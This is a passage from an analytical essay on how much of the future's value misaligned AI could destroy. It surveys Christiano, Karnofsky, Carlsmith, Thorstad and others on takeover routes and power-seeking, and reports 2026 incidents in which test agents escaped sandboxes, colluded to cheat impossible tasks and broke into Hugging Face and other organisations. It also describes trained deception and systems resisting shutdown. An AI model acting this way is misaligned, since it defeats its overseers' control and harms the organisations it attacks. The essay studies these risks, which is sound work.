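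The strong reading of the claim, a loss of over half, requires a much higher probability of takeover. If the severity is 0.9, that probability must be above 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 56%.

It is harder still for takeover to account for most of the whole shortfall. The loss from takeover would have to exceed the value people would have failed to achieve anyway, which is 1 minus the baseline. With a baseline of 0.5, even a certain takeover that destroyed everything would remove only 0.5, which is exactly half the shortfall.

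The result is sensitive to the baseline. The table assumes a takeover probability of 0.2 and a severity of 0.9, but the last column instead shows how probable takeover would have to be to account for most of the shortfall.

| Baseline | Expected loss | Share of baseline lost | Share of whole shortfall | Probability needed for most of the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.018 | 18% | 2% | Impossible |
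| 0.5 | 0.09 | 18% | 15% | Impossible |
| 0.8 | 0.144 | 18% | 42% | Above 28% |
| 0.9 | 0.162 | 18% | 62% | Above 12% |

Someone who thinks misaligned AI will be the main reason the future falls short of its potential must be fairly optimistic about people. If people would waste most of the future's value even with perfectly obedient AI, an AI takeover could not account for most of the loss.

William MacAskill's estimates are close to the top row. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*, he puts humanity's chance of surviving this century above 80%, but expects that if it does survive, the future will be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* explains that not surviving includes anything that soon locks in a future of almost no value, so a ruinous AI takeover is part of the remaining chance of less than 20%.

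Suppose the chance of avoiding such a disaster is exactly 80%, and surviving futures achieve 10% of the value of the best feasible future. Forethought's *Better Futures* puts the gain from preventing every such disaster at 2% of that best feasible value, because it would add 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 10%. Making every surviving future perfect, without reducing the danger, would gain 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. Raising the value of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the danger. But the danger still removes a fifth of the baseline. Someone with these numbers who attributed at least half the danger to misaligned AI could accept the weak reading of the claim and still think humanity had much bigger problems.

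The baseline could also be a world without advanced AI. Suppose people in that world would reach only 0.4. Developing AI would then raise the future's expected value slightly, to 0.41, even though misalignment causes an expected loss of 0.09. In this example, it is true that misaligned AI makes the future worse, but not that developing AI does so overall.

The measurement also depends on which disasters are included in the baseline. Christiano expects AI to speed up history so much that a war that might have been centuries away could arrive within a few years. To people watching, it would look as if crazy AI had started a nuclear war, but the AI systems would have gone through many generations of change and faced many other coordination problems by then. Christiano compared blaming AI for such a war to blaming the industrial revolution for nuclear war, which he thought was a reasonable way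 to do the accounting. But if the machines on both sides were doing what their owners wanted, the war belongs in the baseline, where it lowers the 0.5. Attributing it to misaligned AI would make the takeover figure too large.

### Several large losses

Christiano told Filan, "You can't have that many 20% hits before you're down to no potential left." If each hit removes 20% of what remains, a future worth 100 falls to 80 after one hit, 51.2 after three, and about 11 after ten. If each hit removes 10%, the value falls below 50 after seven hits.

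In the earlier conversation, Christiano argued that few things can reduce the future's value by 10%, or there would be no value left, so one should start out thinking that any particular thing probably doesn't. Two readers of Shah's summary found this odd. One imagined ten death stars in space, each likely to destroy 90% of whatever value the previous one had left. The future's value falls from 100 to 10, then to 1, then to 0.1, and never reaches zero. Any number of such losses is possible, although very little value would soon remain. Christiano's argument therefore works best for someone already confident that plenty of expected value remains.

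The other reader imagined that AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war were each certain to ruin the future unless people solved them. People would have to solve all three problems to gain anything, and would then save all of the future's value. In that world, the loss from AI is zero if either of the other dangers remains and total if neither does.

When losses are less extreme, the fraction lost to one danger can stay the same whether or not other dangers are present. Suppose AI is one of three independent dangers that each remove 20% of the value that would otherwise remain. If AI is the only danger, it removes 20 points out of 100, where 100 is the value of the best feasible future. If the other two are present, it reduces the value from 64 points to 51.2, a loss of 12.8. The fraction is 20% in both cases, as long as the baseline includes the other dangers. This is a good reason to state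 the loss as a fraction of the baseline, although points are more useful for comparing one cause with another.

### Where zero is

A percentage loss only makes sense on a scale whose zero isn't arbitrary. Twenty degrees Celsius isn't twice as warm as ten, because the zero of that scale is a convention. In the worked example, a takeover reduces the value of the future from 0.5 to 0.05, a fall of 90%. Adding 1 to the value of every possible future wouldn't change their ranking or the gaps between them, but the fall would then be from 1.5 to 1.05, or 30%.

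Greaves defines the value of humanity's future as the amount that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. Extinction then has a value of zero by definition. The happiness of distant aliens doesn't affect the calculation, since it would exist whether or not humanity went extinct.

Measuring the loss as a fraction of the baseline's value works only if extinction would be a great loss, which some people deny. Greaves mentions people who give preventing suffering much more weight than creating happiness, and people who think humans harm other species so much that the world would be better without humans. If the baseline is worse than extinction, its value is negative, and it makes no sense to ask what fraction of it AI would destroy. People who hold this view can still compare futures, but only by absolute amounts of value.

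Individual futures can be worse than extinction even if the average one is better. Suppose that the machines fill space with suffering and the result is worth −0.5. The fall from a baseline of 0.5 is then 1, twice the baseline, so the severity is 2. A 20% chance of this lowers the expected value by 0.2, or 40% of the baseline. A severity of 2 also removes the ceiling in the worked example, because at this baseline takeover makes up most of the whole shortfall once its probability is above 50%.

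MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse model the far future by multiplying factors that all lie between zero and one, which leaves out futures of negative value. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* calls this a major mistake, since such futures are not hard to imagine. Christiano's remark about the barren Earth suggests that he expects severity to stay just below 1. Anyone who takes seriously the chance that machines would create suffering on a large scale should use a higher number.

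The asymmetry could be much greater. Many people feel that a hundred billion happy people living in peace would be close to as good as things can get, and that making that world ten times larger wouldn't make it nearly ten times better. But making a world of torture ten times larger does seem to make it about ten times worse. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that if goodness has an upper limit that low and badness has no limit, the worst future could be more than 10²² times as bad as the best is good, because roughly 10²² star systems are within reach. Humanity's survival would then have negative expected value unless the chance of that worst future were below about one in 10²². The paper treats this as a problem for the idea that value has an upper limit, and it is hard to believe that an estimate of AI risk should depend on a probability that small.

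### Which lives count, and when

A totalist adds up the wellbeing of everyone who will ever live, and so would count extinction caused by AI as the loss of the whole future. It is less clear how bad extinction would be on a person-affecting view, which is roughly the view that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone. Killing eight billion people would still be terrible, but the absence of people afterwards might matter little. If an AI takeover kept living people comfortable but left them with no descendants, someone with a person-affecting view might consider it a fairly small loss, while a totalist would consider it one of the worst things that could happen.

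Bostrom assumes that a life is worth the same whenever someone lives it. If instead each year counts 1% less than the year before, a year a century from now counts for 37% as much as this one, and a year a thousand years from now for about 0.004%. An endless future with the same wellbeing every year is then worth only as much as 100 years at today's weight, and the first century contributes 63 of them. A takeover a hundred years from now that ruined everything afterwards could destroy at most 37% of the total value. At this discount rate, the strong reading is false for any takeover that late, however likely or severe.

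Few people are certain of their views on these questions, so they need some way to average over the possible answers. The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, quoted in Future Matters, a newsletter about longtermism, argue that people who think it more plausible that only existing lives count should still give some value to possible future lives, because they could be mistaken. They say there could be so many future lives that a fairly low value for each is often enough to make preventing extinction worthwhile.

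That argument lets the view with the higher stakes dominate, but there are other ways to average. Suppose a person is evenly split between one moral theory on which a takeover would destroy 45% of the value of the best feasible future and another on which it would destroy 5%. If both theories assign the same value to the best feasible future, the average loss is 25%. Suppose instead that the theories agree on how bad it is to stub a toe. If the best future is worth a thousand times as many stubbed toes on the first theory as on the second, the first theory gets far more weight and the average is almost 45%. *Beyond Existential Risk* lists both methods along with several others, and notes that there is no consensus on which is right or on whether such comparisons mean anything.

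### If the danger never passes

A percentage also leaves out how much there is to lose. Under Bostrom's cautious estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. But this estimate assumes that humanity would otherwise last for the billion years that the Earth stays habitable.

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks people who are very worried about existential risk are not entitled to make that assumption. *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad 2023) argues that if existential risk is high, preventing it is much less valuable. An earlier working paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022), developed the argument from a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski.

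In the simplest version, every century is equally valuable and carries the same risk r of ending everything. The expected number of centuries that humanity completes, starting with this one, is (1 − r) ÷ r. If r is 20%, that is four centuries. Now suppose people remove all the risk from this century but none from later ones. They are certain to complete this century and can expect four more, so the total rises from four to five. If r is 1%, the total rises from 99 to 100. The gain is one century in both cases because a higher risk means more danger to remove but a shorter expected future to protect, and the two effects cancel exactly. A gain of one century is worth a great deal, but far less than a billion years of human life.

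The model changes what the worked example means. If a billion good years are worth 1, four centuries are worth less than a millionth. A takeover could still destroy 18% of that baseline, but it would account for almost none of the shortfall from 1. The claim is that AI will destroy value the long-run future could have had, but people who face a 20% risk every century can't expect a long future.

The usual reply is that humanity is living through a "time of perils", a dangerous period that will end fairly soon and leave later centuries almost free of risk. Future Matters describes this as the view of most prominent writers on existential risk, including Ord and Carl Shulman. Suppose the risk is 20% in each of the next three centuries and one in a million per century after that. Humanity then has about a 51% chance of surviving those three centuries, after which it can expect roughly a million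 more. Removing the risk from the first century raises that chance to 64%, which adds nearly 130,000 expected centuries, compared with one if the risk stayed at 20% forever.

Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, accepts that the best way to reconcile high risk with the enormous value of reducing it is to assume a time of perils, in which risk is high now but later falls. He calls this a questionable empirical assumption. There is some reason to believe it. The economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggest that humanity may have become advanced enough to endanger itself before becoming rich enough to spend what safety requires, in which case growth could eventually reduce the risk. People who expect aligned AI to protect civilisation from all other dangers also assume a time of perils, one that ends soon after AI arrives. That is possible, but it is a further prediction, and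 anyone who says that misaligned AI threatens most of a very long future relies on something like it.

### A case that leaves out future generations

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, a 2025 paper for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, the Stanford economist Charles Jones put no value on the far future and still concluded that society should spend heavily on AI risk. He starts from the value of around $10 million that US agencies place on an average American life when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). Jones also compares the danger with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3% and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of GDP by cutting back economic activity.

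In the model, a typical person divides their income between consumption c and safety spending x, and chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is the benefit of consuming now, δ(x) is the chance that AI kills everyone at the end of the period, V is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts it by 1% a year. More safety spending lowers δ but leaves less to consume. Jones assumes a ten-year period and a 1% risk if nobody spends anything on safety. He also assumes that half of that risk is beyond anyone's control and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest.

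With these numbers, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is only 0.5%, the best amount is 8.3%. Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, including initial risks from 0% to 2%. The average was 8.1% of GDP, and about two thirds of the runs justified spending at least 1%. But in a third of them the best amount was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. It is also zero in the original calculation if the initial risk is changed to 0.1%.

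The result depends heavily on how much the spending reduces the risk, and nobody has measured that. Still, the argument applies to people who aren't persuaded by arguments about the long-run future. Someone who rejects longtermism, expects humanity to last only a few more centuries, and gives AI just a 1% chance of killing everyone may still have good reason to spend far more on preventing that.

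However, it does little to support the claim about future value, because the only loss in the model is the death of people now alive. A takeover that left everyone alive, rich and powerless would not raise δ, although it might leave future value 90% below the baseline. Extinction in 2200 would also count as no loss, since everyone now alive would probably be dead by then. When Jones added a single future generation, as large as the present population and with each life worth twice the remaining life of an average living American, the recommended spending rose from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

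## How unwanted goals could come to direct the world

Jones could simply assume a 1% chance that AI kills everyone, because he was asking how much to spend if the danger is that large. Whether it is that large, or ten times larger, depends on how machines that people built to do their work could end up deciding the course of the world. The usual argument has four premises:

1. People will hand most decisions to AI because it does the work more cheaply than they can.
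2. Developers select AI systems by results they can measure, which can produce systems with goals that nobody chose.
3. Systems with such goals can achieve more of what they aim at if they gain and keep power.
4. People won't be able to take back the decisions they have handed over.

### Handing over the work

In his interview with Filan, Christiano imagined a world of 10 billion people and 100 billion AI systems, each about as capable as a person. The AI systems do nearly all the important thinking and run laboratories and shops. Unless people are very careful, AI systems also run most of the armies that matter, so an order to blow up a city goes to them. This could happen without anyone planning it if each firm and ministry hands over one task at a time because AI is cheaper.

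Christiano expected the change to be quick once it started. In 2021 he estimated that the cost of a given level of AI performance halves roughly every year. This hardly matters while AI does little of the world's work, but when AI systems replace workers, halving their cost is more like doubling the workforce. With a constant budget, ten AI workers per person would become eighty in three years. He guessed that AI would go from doubling human productivity to making human labour obsolete in only one to five years.

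Machines without goals of their own might do all this thinking. In *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, pointed out that a collection of narrow tools might manage tasks that seem to require a planner. But he thought it more likely that the ability to plan would be necessary or very helpful for much of what people want from AI. He also thought this ability might emerge in sophisticated systems whether or not anyone wanted it.

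An AI system can have a goal in this sense without being conscious or malicious. In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, which calculates where each move could lead and favours the ones that fit a plan ending in checkmate. He means only this when he writes that a machine "aims" at something.

### Goals that nobody chose

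A hundred billion AI workers would be very good for the world if they were loyal, so the argument depends on a reason to expect disloyal ones. Karnofsky's reason is the way developers train AI. Suppose a developer asks a system questions and rewards the answers he thinks are good, but he is wrong about some of them. The system could learn to answer honestly, or it could learn to work out what the developer believes and tell him that. Both rules earn the same reward when he is right, but the second earns more when he is wrong, so he is unwittingly training the system to deceive him. He could ask a panel to check one answer in every hundred, but then he would be rewarding answers that convince the panel.

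A capable system that makes plans could work out that looking useful and safe for now is the best way to achieve almost any ambitious aim, such as making money or paperclips. Its good results in training would then be weak evidence of what it is aiming for. Karnofsky compares this with evolution, which favoured humans who left more descendants but produced people who want status and pleasure and who invented contraception.

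David Thorstad, the critic of the "time of perils" assumption, also doubts this part of the case for danger. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) concedes that some misalignment is almost certain, since even a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned. But a catastrophe requires a system that cares far too little about people losing control, or has another goal strong enough to outweigh that concern.

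Simple programs do go badly wrong. One that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. But Thorstad thinks a language model trained on text about nearly every subject is much less likely to make such a mistake. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and to say whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had used this scenario as a warning. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

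The refusal is good evidence that the model can recognise what people would object to. It is much weaker evidence of what a model would do with real power, because a system that was only trying to look safe would give the same answer. But Thorstad points out that good behaviour doesn't show that a system's aim is terrible either, and that the argument from training gives no estimate of how far the aim would stray from what people want. Christiano has estimated a 25% to 75% chance that training produces something like real helpfulness if people try hard.

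### The slow route

*What failure looks like* (Christiano 2019), the best-known account of how things might go wrong, describes two routes, one ending in a whimper and the other in a bang. The whimper begins with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. For example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. This method doesn't work for helping Bob figure out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants, because no quick test shows which message helped.

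Machine learning is much better suited to tasks whose results are easy to measure than to tasks whose results are not. People will therefore give AI systems measurable substitutes for their real goals, and eventually meeting the substitutes will no longer achieve those goals.

| What people want | What a system might pursue | Where this could end |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that serve their customers | Profit | Manipulation, extortion and theft |
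| Investments that change the world | Wealth on paper | Advisers who persuade investors that they have had an effect |
| Less crime | Fewer complaints and a greater sense of security | Hidden failures and suppressed complaints |
| Laws that solve problems | Laws that seem to solve problems | Citizens who can no longer see the problems |

For a while people notice these failures and correct them with better measures and new rules. As the economy grows more complicated, they can no longer do this unaided, so they have machines make the corrections and judge those machines, too, by something measurable. Meanwhile, people really are getting richer, and experts disagree about whether anything is wrong. A country that slows down soon falls behind the others. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that people have lost control.

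Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, doubted that this was a separate danger. He argued that a police system that concealed the true level of crime would have to mislead researchers and the public for years, which takes broad and flexible reasoning. Ngo thought people could teach a system that capable to follow a vague instruction like "reduce crime" instead of just improving the statistic. If it deceived them anyway, that would be the familiar case of a machine scheming against its owners. He also thought most institutions were almost immune to over-optimisation, and wished politicians would try harder even to raise GDP. Finally, he argued that people could study a deployed system far more thoroughly than they can check each training example, since whole academic disciplines could analyse its effects.

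Christiano replied that the machines in his story understand the world well, while the people choosing between them rely on trial and error. These people can check whether a system still gets good reviews after a year, but they have no test for whether it is doing what they really want. A system that does what its user means could pass all the same tests as one that does what its user will rate highly. His story also doesn't require competition to get fiercer, because organisations with measurable goals already tend to outgrow the rest. Ngo became more sympathetic to the argument, but still thought that learning to follow people's intentions was the more natural result of training. By then they disagreed mainly about how goals learned on short tasks carry over to long ones, which experiments could help to settle.

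Carl Shulman, commenting on Christiano's essay, doubted that people could keep partial control of the world for long. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and repair the damage, while people who had lost the power to repair it would soon lose nearly everything else. Christiano answered that he thinks people will most likely solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe, so the most likely failures are near misses, in which machines have learned not to kill anyone but still steer the world somewhere people wouldn't choose. He agreed that an open takeover could follow in such a world, perhaps within a year or so.

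### Why power would help

An AI system could achieve almost any aim more easily if it controlled the world, and it can't achieve anything once people switch it off. Most people who want money don't try to conquer the world first, because they couldn't, and many would think it wrong. Karnofsky thinks advanced AI systems might be able to conquer it. He also thinks that training them not to want to would be as hard as training them to be honest, because developers can punish only the power grabs they notice and can stop. He finds this step less convincing than the rest of his argument.

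Power-seeking also requires a system to stick to its goals. One commenter on *What failure looks like* suggested that randomness in a language model's answers would keep it from following a bad plan for long. Another replied that the same randomness would keep it from following any long plan, so it would be safe only because it was weak. That seems right, and since people will pay for AI that can finish long projects, the protection probably won't last. But a system could pursue each project persistently and still have no single aim across projects.

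Thorstad thinks that people who make the power argument run together three claims:

- Power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would therefore pursue power.
- They would pursue so much power that humanity would permanently lose control.

Only the first claim is easy to establish. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. A machine might hold back for similar reasons.

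Alexander Turner and colleagues had tried in 2021 to put the argument on a mathematical footing. They measured the power of a position by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many goals it might have:

power(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's present state, and R is one way of assigning rewards to states. V(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from s onwards under R, with each step's reward counting γ times as much as the one before. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for being in s. The average is over the possible versions of R. Turner and colleagues proved that, for most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, a state with more options gives the agent more power, and that keeping options open is usually the best choice.

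A simplified case shows why many goals might lead an AI agent to avoid being switched off. Suppose that switching the agent off leads to one final state, while staying on lets it choose among three others. If its goal assigns rewards to these four states at random, the "off" state is the best only a quarter of the time, so the agent would avoid the off switch three times out of four.

Thorstad responds by imagining Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around in but never leave. Each state might consist of counting sheep in a different way. If Dreamland has 27 states and there are three outside it, the best state is in Dreamland 90% of the time, so by the same reasoning most agents would go in and count sheep. Either the danger has an absurdly simple solution, or counting states is a poor way to predict what a sophisticated agent will do. Thorstad leans toward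 the second view. He also objects that real agents don't get their goals by randomly shuffling the values they place on outcomes. He could rob an old lady or commit many other crimes against her, but it isn't a lucky accident that he would rather help her across the street.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the argument that they will. He assumes that an agent chooses whatever has the highest expected value by its own standards, and that observers know nothing about those standards. He counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of gambles between outcomes. He proves that, on several versions of this definition, a randomly chosen agent will tend to choose more power over less.

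But many choices can't be ranked this way. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. With option A, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. With option B, it can raise the chance of any one to 25%, and the other nine are again equally likely. An agent that likes every outcome except one should choose A, which guarantees an outcome it likes. An agent that likes only one outcome should choose B, which gives it a 25% chance of that outcome instead of 11%. Neither option gives more power in general, so an observer who doesn't know what the agent wants can't predict its choice.

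The prediction is much firmer if an agent has a good chance of gaining almost absolute power. Whatever the agent wants, it has reason to seek the power to bring about nearly anything, unless its prospects are already very good or it would have to give up too much in the attempt. Tarsney thinks the argument may be little help in predicting what agents will do in a crowded world where none of them can hope for that much power. He doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be random, and he isn't sure how hard it will be to align them.

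None of Christiano's 100 billion AI systems could expect to rule the world alone, so the argument requires a way for many of them to act at the same time.

### Systems that fail together

The second part of Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes one way AI systems could come to have unwanted goals. Developers search through huge numbers of possible systems and keep those that perform well. Some of these may be influence-seekers, which do good work because it brings them more responsibility and resources. Christiano didn't know how common they would be. Many different goals could make a system seek influence, while only a narrow range would match what its developers intended. But developers change a system gradually, and they may get its goals roughly right before it is sophisticated enough to gain anything by pretending to share theirs. He thought it very plausible that influence-seekers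 would appear by default, and possible but less likely that they would appear almost every time even if developers tried very hard to prevent it.

AI systems that seek influence would be hard to remove. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice is the best way to gain influence. Catching a system that seeks influence requires inspectors who can outthink it. Once AI systems are smarter than people, the inspectors will have to be AI systems too, and they may also seek influence.

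For a long time, an influence-seeking system does best by being useful. There are occasional failures, as when an automated company runs off with the money or a police system defends itself against people trying to shut it down. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack leaves people less able to recover, and a few systems stop doing their jobs. The disruption makes the others harder to deal with, so more of them stand to gain by defecting, and the failure spreads. They wouldn't need to coordinate beforehand, because the same crisis would change the best move for all of them.

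The change could also be quiet. Generals might issue an order one day and find that nothing happens. Shulman complained that such descriptions had misled a Vox journalist, who seemed to think the story involved no robot armies. He wrote that by then the machines would control the weapons and could take whatever they wanted by force. Christiano agreed that he had understated how bad the end would be.

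Rival AI systems might prevent this by keeping one another in check. Karnofsky accepts that they might, but he would be very nervous about counting on it. Developers who use similar methods may produce systems with similar aims. Even systems with different aims could cooperate against humans and then divide up the world, especially if they can verify each other's promises more easily than they can verify a human's.

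Rivalry among AI systems also does people little good unless some of the systems are on their side. Two misaligned systems could balance each other for centuries and leave nothing for humans. In the comments on Christiano's essay, Shulman described a case where AI systems seize the United States and China, but Japan's AI systems and robot army stay under human control, and both the AI-controlled and human-controlled states survive. People would then keep part of the future, so the takeover would be less severe than most accounts assume.

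### Taking the decisions back

Christiano gave Filan two reasons why people might be unable to reverse course. First, they would have nobody else who could do the work as efficiently. Second, if they discovered that their 100 billion workers were disloyal, those workers might already control whatever people needed to replace them. He pictured someone who is enormously rich on paper and keeps giving instructions, but nothing happens, and he can't find out whom to hold responsible. Christiano expected that, by default, people wouldn't resist much. If they did, he thought violent conflict could follow.

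*Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) gives several reasons people might let things get this far. A firm that gives up a profitable system loses ground to firms that keep theirs. Companies that benefit will lobby against restrictions, as Facebook did in 2019, when it spent $17 million lobbying the US government. It is hard to tell whether the change is bad while most people are getting better off. Eventually, society can't function without the machines, and the machines may resist any attempt to change them. Rohin Shah commented that he thought dependence and resistance were the main reasons to expect the situation to become permanent.

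Clarke compares this to the British colonisation of New Zealand. Each Maori chief needed guns because other chiefs had them, and trade with the British made the Maori better off at first. Later the British turned to manipulation, confiscation and war, and the Maori lost much of their control over their own future. This illustrates well how individually sensible bargains can add up to a loss of control. But the British had their own goals from the start, and the argument about AI depends partly on showing that AI systems will have goals of their own.

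Many people expect trial and error to solve the problem first, because early failures will be small and developers will have strong reasons to fix them. Carlsmith expects a good number of warnings before any very large failure, and he thinks societies sometimes learn from disasters. His impression, for example, is that armies used chemical weapons less in the Second World War than in the First.

Karnofsky replies that punishing visible failures can teach machines to hide them. Suppose some AI systems embezzle money. Developers retrain or shut down the ones they catch, which leaves honest systems and those that steal only when they can get away with it. Accidents become rarer, and most people conclude the problem is going away. Christiano adds that a society that deals promptly with every small failure may never have a medium-sized one alarming enough to make it act. Competition also discourages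 caution, because developers who spend time and money on safer methods can fall behind those who don't.

One would expect to see fewer accidents whether AI systems were becoming more trustworthy or better at hiding what they do. Karnofsky's reply is therefore a strong objection to the hope that watching behaviour will be enough. It would be much weaker if researchers could examine a system's inner workings and see what it aims at.

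### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith made the most careful attempt to quantify an argument of this kind. He considered AI systems that make plans, understand how gaining power would affect them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. He estimated the probability that each of six premises would be true by 2070, assuming the earlier ones were true.

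| Premise | Probability | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | Progress may be slower |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Simpler tools may be enough |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | Training and testing may catch most of the problems |
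| Some of the systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Earlier warnings may lead people to act |
| The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The machines might create something valuable |

Multiplying these gives

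0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He restated the argument in 2025, and the version that Thorstad quotes has essentially the same six steps.

Multiplying a long list of probabilities can make the result too low. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so every extra premise tends to pull the total down. Ten premises at 90% each come to only 35%. Each estimate must also assume that the earlier premises are true, which is hard to imagine fully. Someone estimating whether power-seeking will grow until humanity loses control has to picture a world where people have already ignored or misread warnings and suffered $1 trillion of damage. If they picture today's world instead, their number will probably be too low. Small errors compound, so raising each of Carlsmith's first five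 probabilities by ten percentage points more than doubles the result, to 12%.

A catastrophe could also happen even if some of the six premises were false. For example, scientists might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, even without a strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore treated the product of his probabilities for the premises as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI before 2070, and thought he might add a percentage point or two for such cases.

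Carlsmith also tried a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, though a shorter argument can hide assumptions that a longer one would reveal. He admitted that this was weak confirmation, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. When he entered low and high estimates for every premise, the result ranged from about 0.1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what was on his mind. He also worried that the story was a very specific way for the future to go, and that the people he discussed it with most mostly found it alarming already.

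Taken at face value, Carlsmith's 2021 figure is too low to support even the weak reading of the claim, because a 5% chance of losing everything is an expected loss of only 5%. But his estimate stops at 2070, and it includes a 35% chance that people won't be able to build the systems by then. Someone who is sure they will be able to, and who accepts his other five numbers, would put the risk at about 8%.

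## What AI systems have already done that nobody wanted

When Carlsmith assigned probabilities to his premises in 2021, no AI system could work alone for days on a complicated project, so he had very little AI behaviour to use as evidence. By late 2026 such systems existed, and some had done things that both their developers and the people affected objected to.

It is easy to read too much into these cases. For unwanted machine goals to ruin the future, four quite different things have to happen:

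- **An unwanted act.** An AI system does something that nobody asked for and nobody involved would approve.
- **A stable unwanted goal.** The system has an aim that it carries from one task to the next, and that survives attempts to train it away.
- **Lasting control.** Systems with such goals make the important decisions, and people can't take those decisions back.
- **Lost long-run value.** The future that follows is worth much less than it would otherwise have been.

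A student who cheats on an impossible exam has done something wrong, but she may never cheat again and is unlikely to end up running the university.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The models escaped their closed test environment, got onto the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes most of this to an unreleased research model similar in scale to OpenAI's public model GPT-5.6 Sol.

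The most detailed account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three outside researchers, two from METR, which tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They pieced the events together from about 1,300 records of what individual agents (running copies of a model, each with its own task) had thought and done, and from the messages the agents had sent each other.

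OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Each had to break into a target program through one particular weakness and was told that any other route would count as failure. Breaking in that way was impossible for perhaps 30% to 40% of the targets. The agents were supposed to work alone, but starting on 8 July, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. By 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to get a passing score by cheating. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

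Nobody wanted this attack. Hugging Face suffered a break-in, and OpenAI, which had wanted a measurement, got a scandal instead. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents understood that the attack was unethical and outside their task and joined in anyway, so it wasn't an honest mistake. During the busiest period, more than 90% of the agents active on the message board quickly took part. At least one refused after deciding that the activity was malicious.

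The conditions were unusual. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure hacking ability, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) argues that the guardrails on its public products would have detected what was happening. The impossible tasks also strongly encouraged the agents to cheat, far more than an ordinary request for help with a spreadsheet would.

CyberScoop (2026) reported that OpenAI found the behaviour had emerged in its research environment in May, more than two months before the attack, and concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had. Axios, in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. This counts against the view that small failures will prompt repairs before large ones happen. OpenAI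 had early failures, skilled staff and strong reasons to act, but it didn't make the repairs until after the break-in.

### Other unwanted acts

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had misconfigured. The break-ins are weaker evidence of misalignment, because a model that is told to attack a practice target and can also reach a real organisation may be trying to follow its instructions. The organisations didn't want the break-ins, but much of the fault may lie with whoever set up the tests.

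News reports are a poor guide to how often AI models overstep, because uneventful runs go unreported. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found 19 unauthorized actions in 122 test runs. All of them occurred in 10 runs, and the other 92% or so had none. If the actions had been spread at random, they would have occurred in about 18 runs, so something about particular runs probably triggered them, perhaps the task or an early decision that the model then followed up.

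At a rate of 8%, ten thousand runs would include about 800 with an unsanctioned action, and OpenAI launched more agents than that in one week of July. The rate depends heavily on the tasks the testers choose, so nobody should apply it to AI use in general.

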